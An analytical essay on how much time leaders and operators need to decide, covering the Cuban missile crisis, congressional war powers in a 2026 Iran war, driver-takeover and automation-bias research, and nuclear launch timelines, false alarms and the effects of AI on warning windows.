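The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of leaders who chose better because they had time. On the morning of 16 October, President Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He met his advisers shortly before noon, and they mostly discussed how large an air attack to make. At the end of the meeting, Kennedy said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles. He left open whether to also bomb airfields and other targets, and whether to invade. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not suggest a blockade as an alternative until that evening.

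Over the next few days the group changed its mind. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor, and the president's brother Robert took up the argument. The group also considered that Kennedy could follow a failed blockade with bombing, but couldn't take back a bombing raid. By the night of 18 October most of the advisers leaned towards a blockade, although the military chiefs still urged an attack the next day. Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the air strike told him that the strike was not certain to destroy every missile. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

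President Kennedy said in a television interview in December 1962 that if he and his advisers had been forced to act in the first twenty-four hours of the Cuban missile crisis, they would probably have chosen less prudently. Robert Kennedy said much the same in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*.

Historians have reason to be careful with this account, partly because both Kennedy brothers had an interest in making the decision look wise. Sheldon Stern, a former Kennedy Library historian who listened to the secret recordings of the meetings, found that Robert Kennedy was often more aggressive than his memoir suggests. On the first day, Robert wondered aloud about staging an incident as a pretext for invasion. Stern also concludes that the president repeatedly steered his advisers away from war. If he is right, the outcome may have depended more on who was president than on how long the discussion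 lasted.

During the week, new photographs also showed sites for longer-range missiles, and the air force's doubts about the strike became clearer. The extra time therefore gave the advisers new information, which is a different benefit from time to think about what they already knew. Kennedy also might not have bombed Cuba on 16 October even if he had been in a hurry, because the forces weren't ready that day and his advisers wanted more photographs first.

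After a week of discussion during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers still did not know that the Soviet Union had more than 40,000 troops in Cuba, about four times the American estimate, and roughly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads that an invading army might have faced. Kennedy's decision not to invade looks better today partly because of dangers that none of his advisers had identified.

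More time did not always make Kennedy's advisers more cautious during the Cuban missile crisis. By 27 October 1962, many of them again favoured an air strike. On 23 October, Kennedy had approved in principle a plan to bomb any anti-aircraft site that shot down an American spy plane. When a Soviet crew shot one down on 27 October, killing the pilot, he had enough time to reconsider the plan and put off the reprisal.

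The crisis shows that people who favour an attack within hours of hearing bad news can change their minds within days. One case can't show how much of the change came from having more time, because the information, the president and the people in the room also mattered. The treatment of Congress is more useful for testing Scheuerman's claim. Kennedy briefed congressional leaders on 22 October, about two hours before he spoke to the nation. Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright, two of the most experienced senators on military and foreign affairs, argued for an invasion. They had just heard the news, and they reacted much as the president's advisers had six days earlier.

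The executive had deliberated for almost a week, while the legislature had barely an hour. Kennedy could have called in the congressional leaders on any of those days, but he kept them out because he feared a leak and wanted to announce the missiles and his response together. He went on campaign trips to avoid suspicion, and when he cut one short, his press secretary told reporters he had a cold. This is the gap Saward describes between public and private speed, with the mayor's roles reversed. Secrecy gave Kennedy more time to deliberate but limited deliberation to the people he chose.

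### How the war with Iran began in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A month earlier, on 29 January, Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, had introduced the US Senate's *S.J. Res. 104* (2026). It would have ordered the president to withdraw American forces from hostilities against Iran unless Congress had authorised them, while still letting him defend against an attack. The Senate sent it to committee the same day and took no further action until 4 March, according to the official actions copied by Bill Sponsor (2026), a legislative tracking site. Under the expedited rules they invoked, the sponsors could have asked the full Senate to take it up after about ten days. Congress therefore had time to debate the war before it began but did not use it.

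Some members heard from the administration beforehand. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the debate of 4 March that the "Gang of Eight", the congressional and intelligence committee leaders who receive the most sensitive briefings, had met once and got a phone call just before the attack (Congressional Record, 2026). A larger group of about twenty had also met once. He said his own committee had not held a hearing on the matter in over a year, whereas officials had testified and answered members' questions before the votes on Afghanistan and Iraq.

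Trump gave his reasons afterwards, in a report that the White House (2026) sent to Congress on 2 March. He wrote that diplomacy had failed and that the threat from Iran had become "untenable". Meeks pointed out that he did not call an attack imminent. He also did not explain why he had chosen 28 February. *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress* (Manes, 2026) notes that he did not explain why he had not asked Congress first. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, told the House that the threat had been imminent "for the last 40 years". A threat that has lasted that long may be a reason for war, but it does not explain why the president had to act that weekend.

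The public record therefore suggests that the president chose the date, though classified intelligence may have contained an urgent reason that the report left out. The attack also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and an opportunity to strike him might have lasted only hours. That could explain the hour of the attack, and secrecy about the hour is easy to defend. But a brief opportunity explains less well why Congress didn't debate in January or February whether to go to war at all. In October 2002, Congress authorised force against Iraq five months before the invasion, without setting a date. A public debate might have sent Khamenei into hiding, but Kaine and Paul's resolution was already public.

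None of this depended on fast technology. Software proposed targets once the war had begun, but its speed did not force the president to decide before Congress could meet. He evidently had time to call the congressional leaders, which takes minutes. He decided alone because he wanted to surprise Iran and because few people in Congress insisted on being asked.

Congress held its main debate only after the fighting started. On 4 March the Senate rejected the motion to take up Kaine's resolution by 47 votes to 53. The House debated a similar measure for two hours that day and rejected it on 5 March by 212 to 219, as KIOS reported in *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026). Republicans largely supported the campaign, and Senator Kevin Cramer defended the president's decision to act without a vote.

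The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was Congress's attempt to build delay and deadlines into war, much as Saward recommends. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to stop after 60 days unless Congress agrees, with a possible 30-day extension. Trump reported the hostilities with Iran on time. On 1 May, when the 60 days ran out, he told Congress that they had "terminated", because there had been a ceasefire since 7 April (Axios, *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"*, 2026). Senators replied on 7 June that his reading contradicted the text of the law, in a letter published by Tim Kaine's Senate office (2026). The deadline passed without forcing a vote or a withdrawal, which supports Saward's point that political timetables matter only when somebody enforces them.

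The House passed a resolution to end the war in early June, and the Senate adopted it on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, almost four months after the first strikes. According to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026), this was the first time both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities since the 1973 law took effect. But the measure was not legally binding (*In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, NPR, 2026), and the strikes resumed on 7 July.

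On 23 July, almost five months into the war, the House passed another resolution and the Senate rejected a similar one. The White House had urged members to vote against them, saying that defending the country "requires the ability to act decisively", according to KIRO 7's *House again passes a resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*. The Senate rejected another resolution on 24 September, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*.

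Acting first also reduced the number of votes the president needed. He would have needed a majority in both chambers to authorise the war before it began. Once it had started, he could veto a bill to end it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He could therefore continue the war with the support of just over a third of either chamber.

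## How long a person needs to judge a machine's recommendation

Presidents and legislatures often have days or weeks to decide, even when they act as if they don't, but a person checking a machine's recommendation may have only seconds. How much she can understand in that time depends on what the machine recommends, how well she already knows the situation, and whether the facts she needs are on the screen. Few researchers have measured this in military units, so most of the evidence comes from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars.

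### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around her. In the 1980s Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A radar operator perceives a dot on her screen, with its height and speed. She comprehends that the dot is probably an airliner, because it is climbing along a civil air route. She projects that it will pass ten kilometres north of her ship in four minutes.

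Perception takes time because people can look closely at only one place at a time, so the operator has to check several displays in turn. To comprehend what she sees, she has to compare it with what she remembers, and sometimes look for something that is missing, such as a flight plan. Projection usually depends on change, which takes time to appear. She can read the aircraft's altitude in one look, but she needs two looks, some seconds apart, to tell whether it is descending. Skill can't remove this delay, although a computer that has tracked the aircraft for longer can show her the trend.

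### Drivers taking back control

In some automated cars, the driver can read or watch a film until the car meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over. The takeover time is the interval between that signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is how long the driver has to take over, and it roughly corresponds to a decision window.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on handovers of control between vehicles and drivers. In one meta-analysis it cites, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 seconds in the fastest study to 19.79 seconds in the slowest, with an average of 2.72 seconds across studies. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for the slowest.

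A driver can also take the wheel without knowing what is around him. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, a simulator study by the German insurers' accident research group UDV, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 as they took over from the automation after a very distracting drive. Ninety per cent had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds and switched off the automation within 7 to 8. They took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, glances the researchers treated as signs of awareness.

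The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) found a similar gap. Researchers put 97 drivers in simulators and gave them something to do on the way, such as playing Tetris, solving a sudoku or moving cotton balls into a cup to simulate eating popcorn. Few drivers checked their mirrors, and some took longer to take over than the ten seconds allowed under the rules for automated lane-keeping systems. Drivers with a phone tended to take over quickly, but often kept using it as they began to drive. Takeover time alone therefore does not show whether a driver is paying attention to the road. A military log of how fast an officer approved each target would have the same weakness.

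People also respond faster when they have less time, so their speed in an emergency doesn't show how long they need. In Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's simulator tests, which involved no emergencies, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those with a second task took much longer, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. EE World Online reported that the two researchers warned designers not to base ordinary handovers on data from emergencies.

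Other experiments vary the length of the warning and measure what drivers miss. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a hidden hazard. The drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a possible pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Drivers then need time to act on what they have seen. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers did best with about 5 to 6 seconds left after consciously resuming control. Adding that to an average takeover time of just under 3 seconds gives a total of about 8 seconds, and slower drivers would need more.

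### The three-second and seven-second figures

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses this research to argue that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that they gain little from more time after about seven. It uses these figures to support a five-second minimum before most lethal engagements.

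The figures probably come from *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). In that study, 34 people watched animated clips showing a driver's view of a three-lane motorway. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. They then placed the cars on an overhead map of the road and marked whether each was faster than their own car, slower or the same speed.

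In the paper's pilot study, seven people pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over. The shortest time was 3 seconds, and 12 was generally enough. In the main experiment, participants' memory of which lane each car was in did not improve after 3 seconds of watching, and their counts of the cars stopped improving significantly after 7. Their estimates of where the cars were improved until about 12 seconds, and their estimates of speed were still improving at 20.

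After seven seconds, people got little better at counting cars, but they went on learning how fast the cars were moving, which a driver needs to know to predict a collision. It is therefore misleading to say that people gain little after that point. Lu and colleagues wrote that their experiment mostly tested perception, and that nobody could recommend a single lead time because it depends so much on the traffic. They also thought they might have underestimated the time people need, because their participants were young people at an engineering university who knew the test was coming and had nothing to distract them.

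Some of these qualifications were soon dropped. The summary of *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) gives about 7 seconds as the time visually distracted drivers need to regain situation awareness. Only the body of the paper explains that this means knowing the number and positions of the cars. In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang gave 31 people between 6 and 60 seconds to prepare to leave a motorway, and the participants' awareness levelled off only at 16 to 30 seconds.

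In the 2020 experiment, 32 people also watched clips, some of which ended with a stationary car just ahead, and chose whether to swerve left, swerve right or only brake. They chose badly after one second. With 3 to 9 seconds, they chose correctly in 75 to 80 per cent of the dangerous situations, but the longer clips in that range gave them little advantage over the shorter ones. The researchers think this was because the cars blocking one side or the other became apparent only near the end, so the earlier seconds contained little useful information.

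Participants did not always need a full picture of the road to choose correctly. Of those who correctly swerved right, 31 per cent did not place a car in the left lane afterwards, even though the car there was the reason not to go left. They may have seen it and forgotten it, or chosen the right lane simply because it looked clear.

### How far driving resembles targeting

ARI calls these drivers a close civilian analogy, and in some ways they are. A driver who looks up from a film and an officer who receives an unexpected alert both have to make sense of a moving scene they weren't following, and both rely on human eyesight and memory to do it. The driving studies are therefore a fair guide to the minimum time a person needs to take in a simple display.

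But a driver sees the other cars himself and hardly ever has to ask whether they are cars. An officer sees a symbol that software and other people have produced from radar, photographs or intercepted calls. If the software has matched a phone to the wrong man, she can study the symbol for an hour without finding the mistake. She also has to judge whether the target is military and whether the strike would cause excessive harm to civilians, and the driving experiments required no comparable judgments.

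Some officers, such as one who has watched the same truck for three hours, need less time than a driver does because they already know most of what a new arrival would have to learn. But when the target is unfamiliar, 7 seconds of looking is better evidence of the time needed to count the vehicles in a picture than of the time needed to decide whether to attack them.

### Speed and accuracy in a simple choice

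Psychologists describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It applies to quick choices between two answers. Suppose a volunteer watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to say whether most of them are moving left or right. Each moment gives her a little evidence, some of it misleading. In the model, the evidence forms a running total that starts at zero and drifts unsteadily towards the correct answer. She answers "right" when the total reaches *a* and "left" when it reaches −*a*. Two formulas follow:

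error = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here *a* is the amount of evidence she demands, *v* is its quality and *s* is the noise. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number inside the brackets grows. The units of time are arbitrary, and they leave out the time she takes to see the dots and press a button. With *s* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Evidence demanded (*a*) | Quality (*v*) | Mean time | Errors |
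|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.93 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.19 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 50% |

If the volunteer halves the evidence she demands, from 1 to 0.5, her time falls from 0.76 to 0.23 units, but her errors rise from 12 to 27 per cent. If the quality of the evidence also doubles, her errors fall back to 12 per cent and her time falls further, to 0.19 units.

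When the evidence is worthless (*v* = 0), the mean time becomes a²/s², so demanding twice as much evidence makes her take four times as long, and she is still wrong half the time. If an enemy has faked a signal so that the evidence points the wrong way on balance (*v* = −1), demanding twice as much evidence (raising *a* from 0.5 to 1) increases her error rate from 73 to 88 per cent.

The model assumes a choice between two fixed answers, one of them correct, and political judgement doesn't work that way. In the Cuban missile crisis, extra hours gave Kennedy's advisers another option, the blockade, and the model cannot represent the addition of an option. The advisers could also disagree about what counted as an error, since one might most fear a war and another the loss of an ally's trust. The percentages therefore don't apply to a president. The model is more useful for narrow questions of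 identification, such as whether an aircraft is friendly.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A machine's advice affects how people use the time they have. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, leads to two kinds of mistake. An operator makes an error of omission if she misses a threat because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission if she follows a wrong recommendation. People tend to make more of these mistakes with a consistently accurate machine because they stop checking it. This is partly reasonable. If a machine is wrong once in a thousand cases, nearly every check finds no error, but an operator who stops checking will miss the error when it happens.

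People also reject good advice from machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correct data about the aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of a crew overriding its computer under extreme stress.

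Kahn and her co-authors tested both tendencies on cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets to take part for a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the study. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or under and had some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds without time pressure, then ten real ones, five easier and five harder. In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still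 in testing.

The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often after advice from a well-tested source as after advice from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

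The researchers also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of rounds. These figures are hard to interpret. The totals are about as large as the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept a correct answer in those rounds did not reject the AI's advice.

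The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and they answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. They also took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. None of them was yet an officer, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment did not measure errors of omission.

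The West Point experiment does not show how time pressure affects automation bias. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft, but the time limit varied with the difficulty of the picture, and the researchers report no separate effect of time. ARI states that automation bias gets worse as people have less time. That is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to give people the same pictures and advice with different time limits.

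### When experienced people decide well in seconds

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders, expecting them to describe how they compared their options. Mostly the commanders said they hadn't compared any. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of something that had worked before and imagined doing it. If they foresaw no problem, they went ahead. Otherwise they changed the plan or thought of another.

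In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house with a fire in the kitchen. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than he expected and the fire was strangely quiet. He noticed that the pattern was wrong and ordered everyone out before he could explain why. The floor soon collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them.

Klein also helped compare chess games played at tournament speed with fast games that allowed about six seconds a move. Strong players chose moves nearly as well in the fast games, whereas weaker players made many more blunders. Experience evidently reduces the time a person needs, at least in chess.

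In 2009 Klein wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist much more sceptical of intuition, to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that people should trust quick expert judgement only if two conditions hold. The situation has to be regular enough for the same signs to mean the same thing each time, and the expert needs long practice with prompt feedback on mistakes. Confidence is not enough, since people can feel confident about things nobody could predict.

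Even trained observers do best on easy cases. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists looked at X-rays for a quarter of a second. They detected 70 per cent of the obvious cancers and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 per cent.

A ship's crew can practise against hundreds of simulated missiles, whose flight obeys physics, and learn at once whether each response worked. That comes fairly close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions, as long as the real attack resembles the simulations. An officer who approves strikes on suspected fighters may never learn whether the people killed were fighters, and the enemy will change its habits to avoid her strikes. No president has had practice answering a real nuclear attack. Klein's work therefore supports quick decisions by the ship's crew much more than by the officer or the president.

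Automation can also erode the expertise it relies on. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who mostly watch a machine lose the skills they will need when it fails. A young officer who has only approved a computer's suggestions may decide as fast as one of Klein's fire commanders without having learned what a suspicious case looks like.

### What extra time can and cannot do

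More time helps only if a person can use it to learn something relevant. With another minute per target, the officer with 300 targets still could not read the files behind each score, but she might have time to read a one-page summary of the evidence for and against. Even an hour may not help if the source behind the score is too secret for her to see.

An officer judging a machine's recommendation also needs the authority to refuse it. Kahn and her co-authors warn that standing procedures could require military staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If an officer followed such a procedure, the mistake would be her superiors' rather than a result of her own automation bias. More time would change little unless she could reject a recommendation without having to prove the machine wrong.

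Finally, the officer needs something she can do when she is unsure. An unsure driver can usually brake, which often isn't the best choice but makes a crash less severe. Many participants in the 2020 experiment braked when they could have swerved. An officer watching a parked truck can ask for another photograph and decide later. If the truck is about to drive into a crowded market, waiting may mean losing the target or striking it among civilians, so she needs a plan for following it.

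Even when these conditions hold, more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues find that takeovers go better when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. A driver who is asked to take over long before he can see why may think the request is a false alarm and go back to his film.

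## Minutes to decide on a nuclear warning

A nuclear missile fired from a Russian silo takes about half an hour to reach the United States. The president can deliberate only in the minutes not needed to check the warning and carry out an order. Those minutes matter most for launch under attack, which for the United States mainly concerns land-based missiles, because they can't leave their silos to escape the incoming warheads.

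### The American launch timeline

Bruce Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer who went on to campaign against nuclear weapons, timed each step in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*:

| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the hot exhaust of the missiles | 0–1 | 1 |
| Warning teams assess the threat and report | 1–4 | 3 |
| Officers reach the president and available advisers | 4–9 | 5 |
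| The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president | 9–10 | 1 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 7 |
| The president gives the order and the Pentagon sends it | 17–20 | 3 |
| Crews authenticate the order and prepare their missiles | 20–22 | 2 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 5 |

The first Russian warheads land between the 27th and the 30th minute. That leaves between 7 minutes (27 − 10 − 10) and 10 minutes (30 − 10 − 10) to deliberate.

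Ground radars detect the missiles only between the 10th and 15th minute, so a president who decides straight after the briefing is relying on satellites alone. Waiting for the radar data gives the president stronger evidence but may leave only two minutes to decide.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives a lower estimate in a timeline it made for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which leaves the president two or three minutes at best. Both timelines start from roughly half an hour, so the difference comes from how long they allow for the other steps. The real procedures are secret, so outsiders can't tell which timeline is more accurate.

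NTI also gives a much longer time, 18 to 28 minutes, but this figure subtracts only the time crews need to launch, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. Detection, assessment and the briefing must also fit within those 18 to 28 minutes.

The president decides alone. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. Blair writes that about ten other senior advisers and commanders may be on the call. They only listen unless the president asks for their views, and some have failed to connect in time in exercises and real events. NTI reports that Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, described the system as "designed for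 speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

Missiles from a submarine near the American coast would arrive sooner, in about 10 to 15 minutes by common estimates. At 15 minutes, Blair's steps leave no time to deliberate, even if the president wants only the first American missiles to escape: 15 − 10 − 5 = 0. At 12 minutes, the steps take 3 minutes too long. A 1968 history by the US Strategic Air Command, published in part by the National Security Archive (2019), already suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarines that could attack missile sites.

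American submarines at sea face no such deadline. In Blair's timeline, they begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed.

### India and Pakistan

Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a ballistic missile could fly between India and Pakistan in as little as 300 seconds. According to Scientific American, India has imported an Israeli radar that could determine such a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch. That would leave 190 seconds to check the warning, find the prime minister, decide and launch. American specialists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

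For this reason, the three physicists urged both countries not to install early-warning systems. In *When early warning is no warning* (2004), they argued that the systems would have no significant use and would make accidental nuclear war more likely. A three-minute warning might give a leader time to reach a shelter. But if that is too little time to make a sound decision to fire, a government is safer without procedures that invite leaders to make a firing decision that quickly.

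Cruise missiles make the problem harder. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, a 2026 article, gives flight times of two to five minutes for India's supersonic BrahMos to reach Pakistani territory and ten to fifteen minutes for Pakistan's slower cruise missiles to reach India. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos into Pakistan. The missile carried no live warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

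A crisis can last for days even when missile flight times are short. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged air, missile and drone strikes over several days. According to a commentary in Asia Times, restraint, private contacts and outside mediation limited the escalation. India's declared policy is to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and it can wait to retaliate if enough of its weapons and leaders would survive an attack.

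### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet attack. Someone had loaded a test scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. According to press reports at the time, the alarm lasted about six minutes. Officers ended it by checking data directly from the satellites and radars, which had detected no attack.

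On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip made warning screens show another false Soviet attack, and bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles displayed rose and fell without any pattern, and the sensors again detected nothing. According to contemporary reports, the alarm lasted about three minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, recalled that an aide woke him one night with a report of 2,200 missiles. He was about to call Carter when the aide called back to say it was a mistake. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

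Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. By his own account he decided within about five minutes, but some twenty minutes passed before he could be sure. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

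Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the defence analyst Paul Scharre, writes that if Petrov had reported an attack, his report would almost certainly have triggered retaliation. That probably overstates his power, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide, and their ground radars would soon have shown no incoming missiles. But an officer would have told them the attack was real, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with an American congressman aboard.

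The last of the four began on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear response. By most accounts, officers took around eight minutes to establish that the rocket was not heading for Russia, though some specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow seriously expected an attack.

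Independent evidence settled both American alarms, because the computers were at fault and the sensors were working. In 1983 Petrov judged the alarm false before evidence confirmed it. Time mattered most in 1995, because officers had to track the rocket for several minutes to see where it was going. None of the alarms lasted as long as a missile's flight from Russia to America, but an eight-minute alarm would last for most of a submarine-launched missile's flight. All of these cases ended well, so they can't show how likely the next one is to do so.

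A calculation shows why a second source of evidence is worth so much. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If it sounds, the probability of a real attack is:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 50 per cent, and a third alarm raises it to 99.9 per cent. These figures hold only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. American procedure therefore requires two sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar.

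The political situation matters as much as the second sensor. If war looks so close that the chance of an attack today is one in a thousand, a single alarm raises that chance to about 50 per cent. Officers are right to take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but doing so also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

### How AI could lengthen or shorten the window

Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present the information. Satellites detect a ballistic missile about a minute after launch, so earlier detection could save about a minute at most. If software halved the nine minutes between detection and the end of the briefing, the president would have 11.5 minutes to decide instead of 7.

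That gain is worth having only if officers can still check a warning against each sensor's data, as they could when displays were faulty in 1979 and 1980. If one AI program merges all the sensor data into a single probability, the president may receive one assessment that looks like several independent ones, and one error in the program can affect how all the data is interpreted.

AI could help more with weapons that existing sensors may miss. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight, so a reliable way to detect them would create warning time where there is none now.

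Software might also detect preparations for an attack days in advance. The Soviet Union tried this in the 1980s with a computer system called VRYAN, which tracked signs such as American stocks of donated blood and the movements of senior officials. Scharre told Rodriguez that it ran on bad data, because KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports. A modern version would have better data, but nobody could verify its accuracy without a set of real surprise nuclear attacks to test it on. It is safer to call advisers together in response to such a system's warning than to fire.

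Other uses of AI could reduce the time available to decide. AI could help missiles and hypersonic gliders get past defences, and gliders fly low enough that ground radars detect them later than ordinary warheads. Software could also shorten a briefing by leaving out doubts and alternatives, which would save minutes but leave decision-makers less able to deliberate.

AI could also make a government fear that it will lose its weapons if it waits. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found growing concern that the United States could use AI to find and destroy China's missiles, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI might cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90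 seconds or less. This is an outside forecast, and the article gives no evidence that Washington plans such a change or that AI can yet locate hidden missiles.

If the 90 seconds covered only assessment and briefing, a U.S. president facing a Russian attack would have several more minutes to think. But the same software would give Chinese planners reason to worry that the United States could find a mobile launcher and strike it before it moved. They might respond by preparing their own forces to launch more quickly, which would leave China's president less time to decide.

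### Whether a faster answer gains anything

A state under missile attack seems to gain nothing by responding sooner than it must. If no warhead can reach the silos before the 27th minute, a launch order in the 5th minute saves no more missiles than one in the 17th. The extra twelve minutes give radars time to confirm or refute the warning. Bombers can take off at once, since their crews can turn back, and submarines can wait for hours.

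The argument fails if the attack might destroy the means of giving the order. Suppose a submarine's missile will hit Washington in the 12th minute and the president can't leave in time. If the briefing ends in the 10th minute, two minutes remain to give an order. If the Pentagon must also send the order before the missile hits, which takes about three minutes in Blair's timeline, no time is left to decide. Blair expects the nuclear headquarters near Omaha to take over if the Pentagon is out of action, but the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that getting a usable decision from a successor will be very difficult if the president dies before acting.

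Speed can also help a state that wants to destroy an enemy's remaining missiles before they are launched. In that case no incoming weapon sets the deadline, and the state that hurries is attacking as well as defending itself. A government can address the first of these two exceptions by protecting its leaders and communications, which gives it less reason to fire early.

### The dispute over launch under attack

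In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. William Chambers, John Warden and two colleagues carried it out at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, and interviewed 33 specialists. Their report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), recommends keeping the option to launch promptly.

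Their main reason is deterrence. A Russian planner who expects the American silos to be full when the warheads arrive might hope to destroy hundreds of missiles and then force Washington to back down. If the silos may be empty by then, the planner can't count on this. Chambers and colleagues also worry that a president might hesitate when a prompt strike would prevent further attacks.

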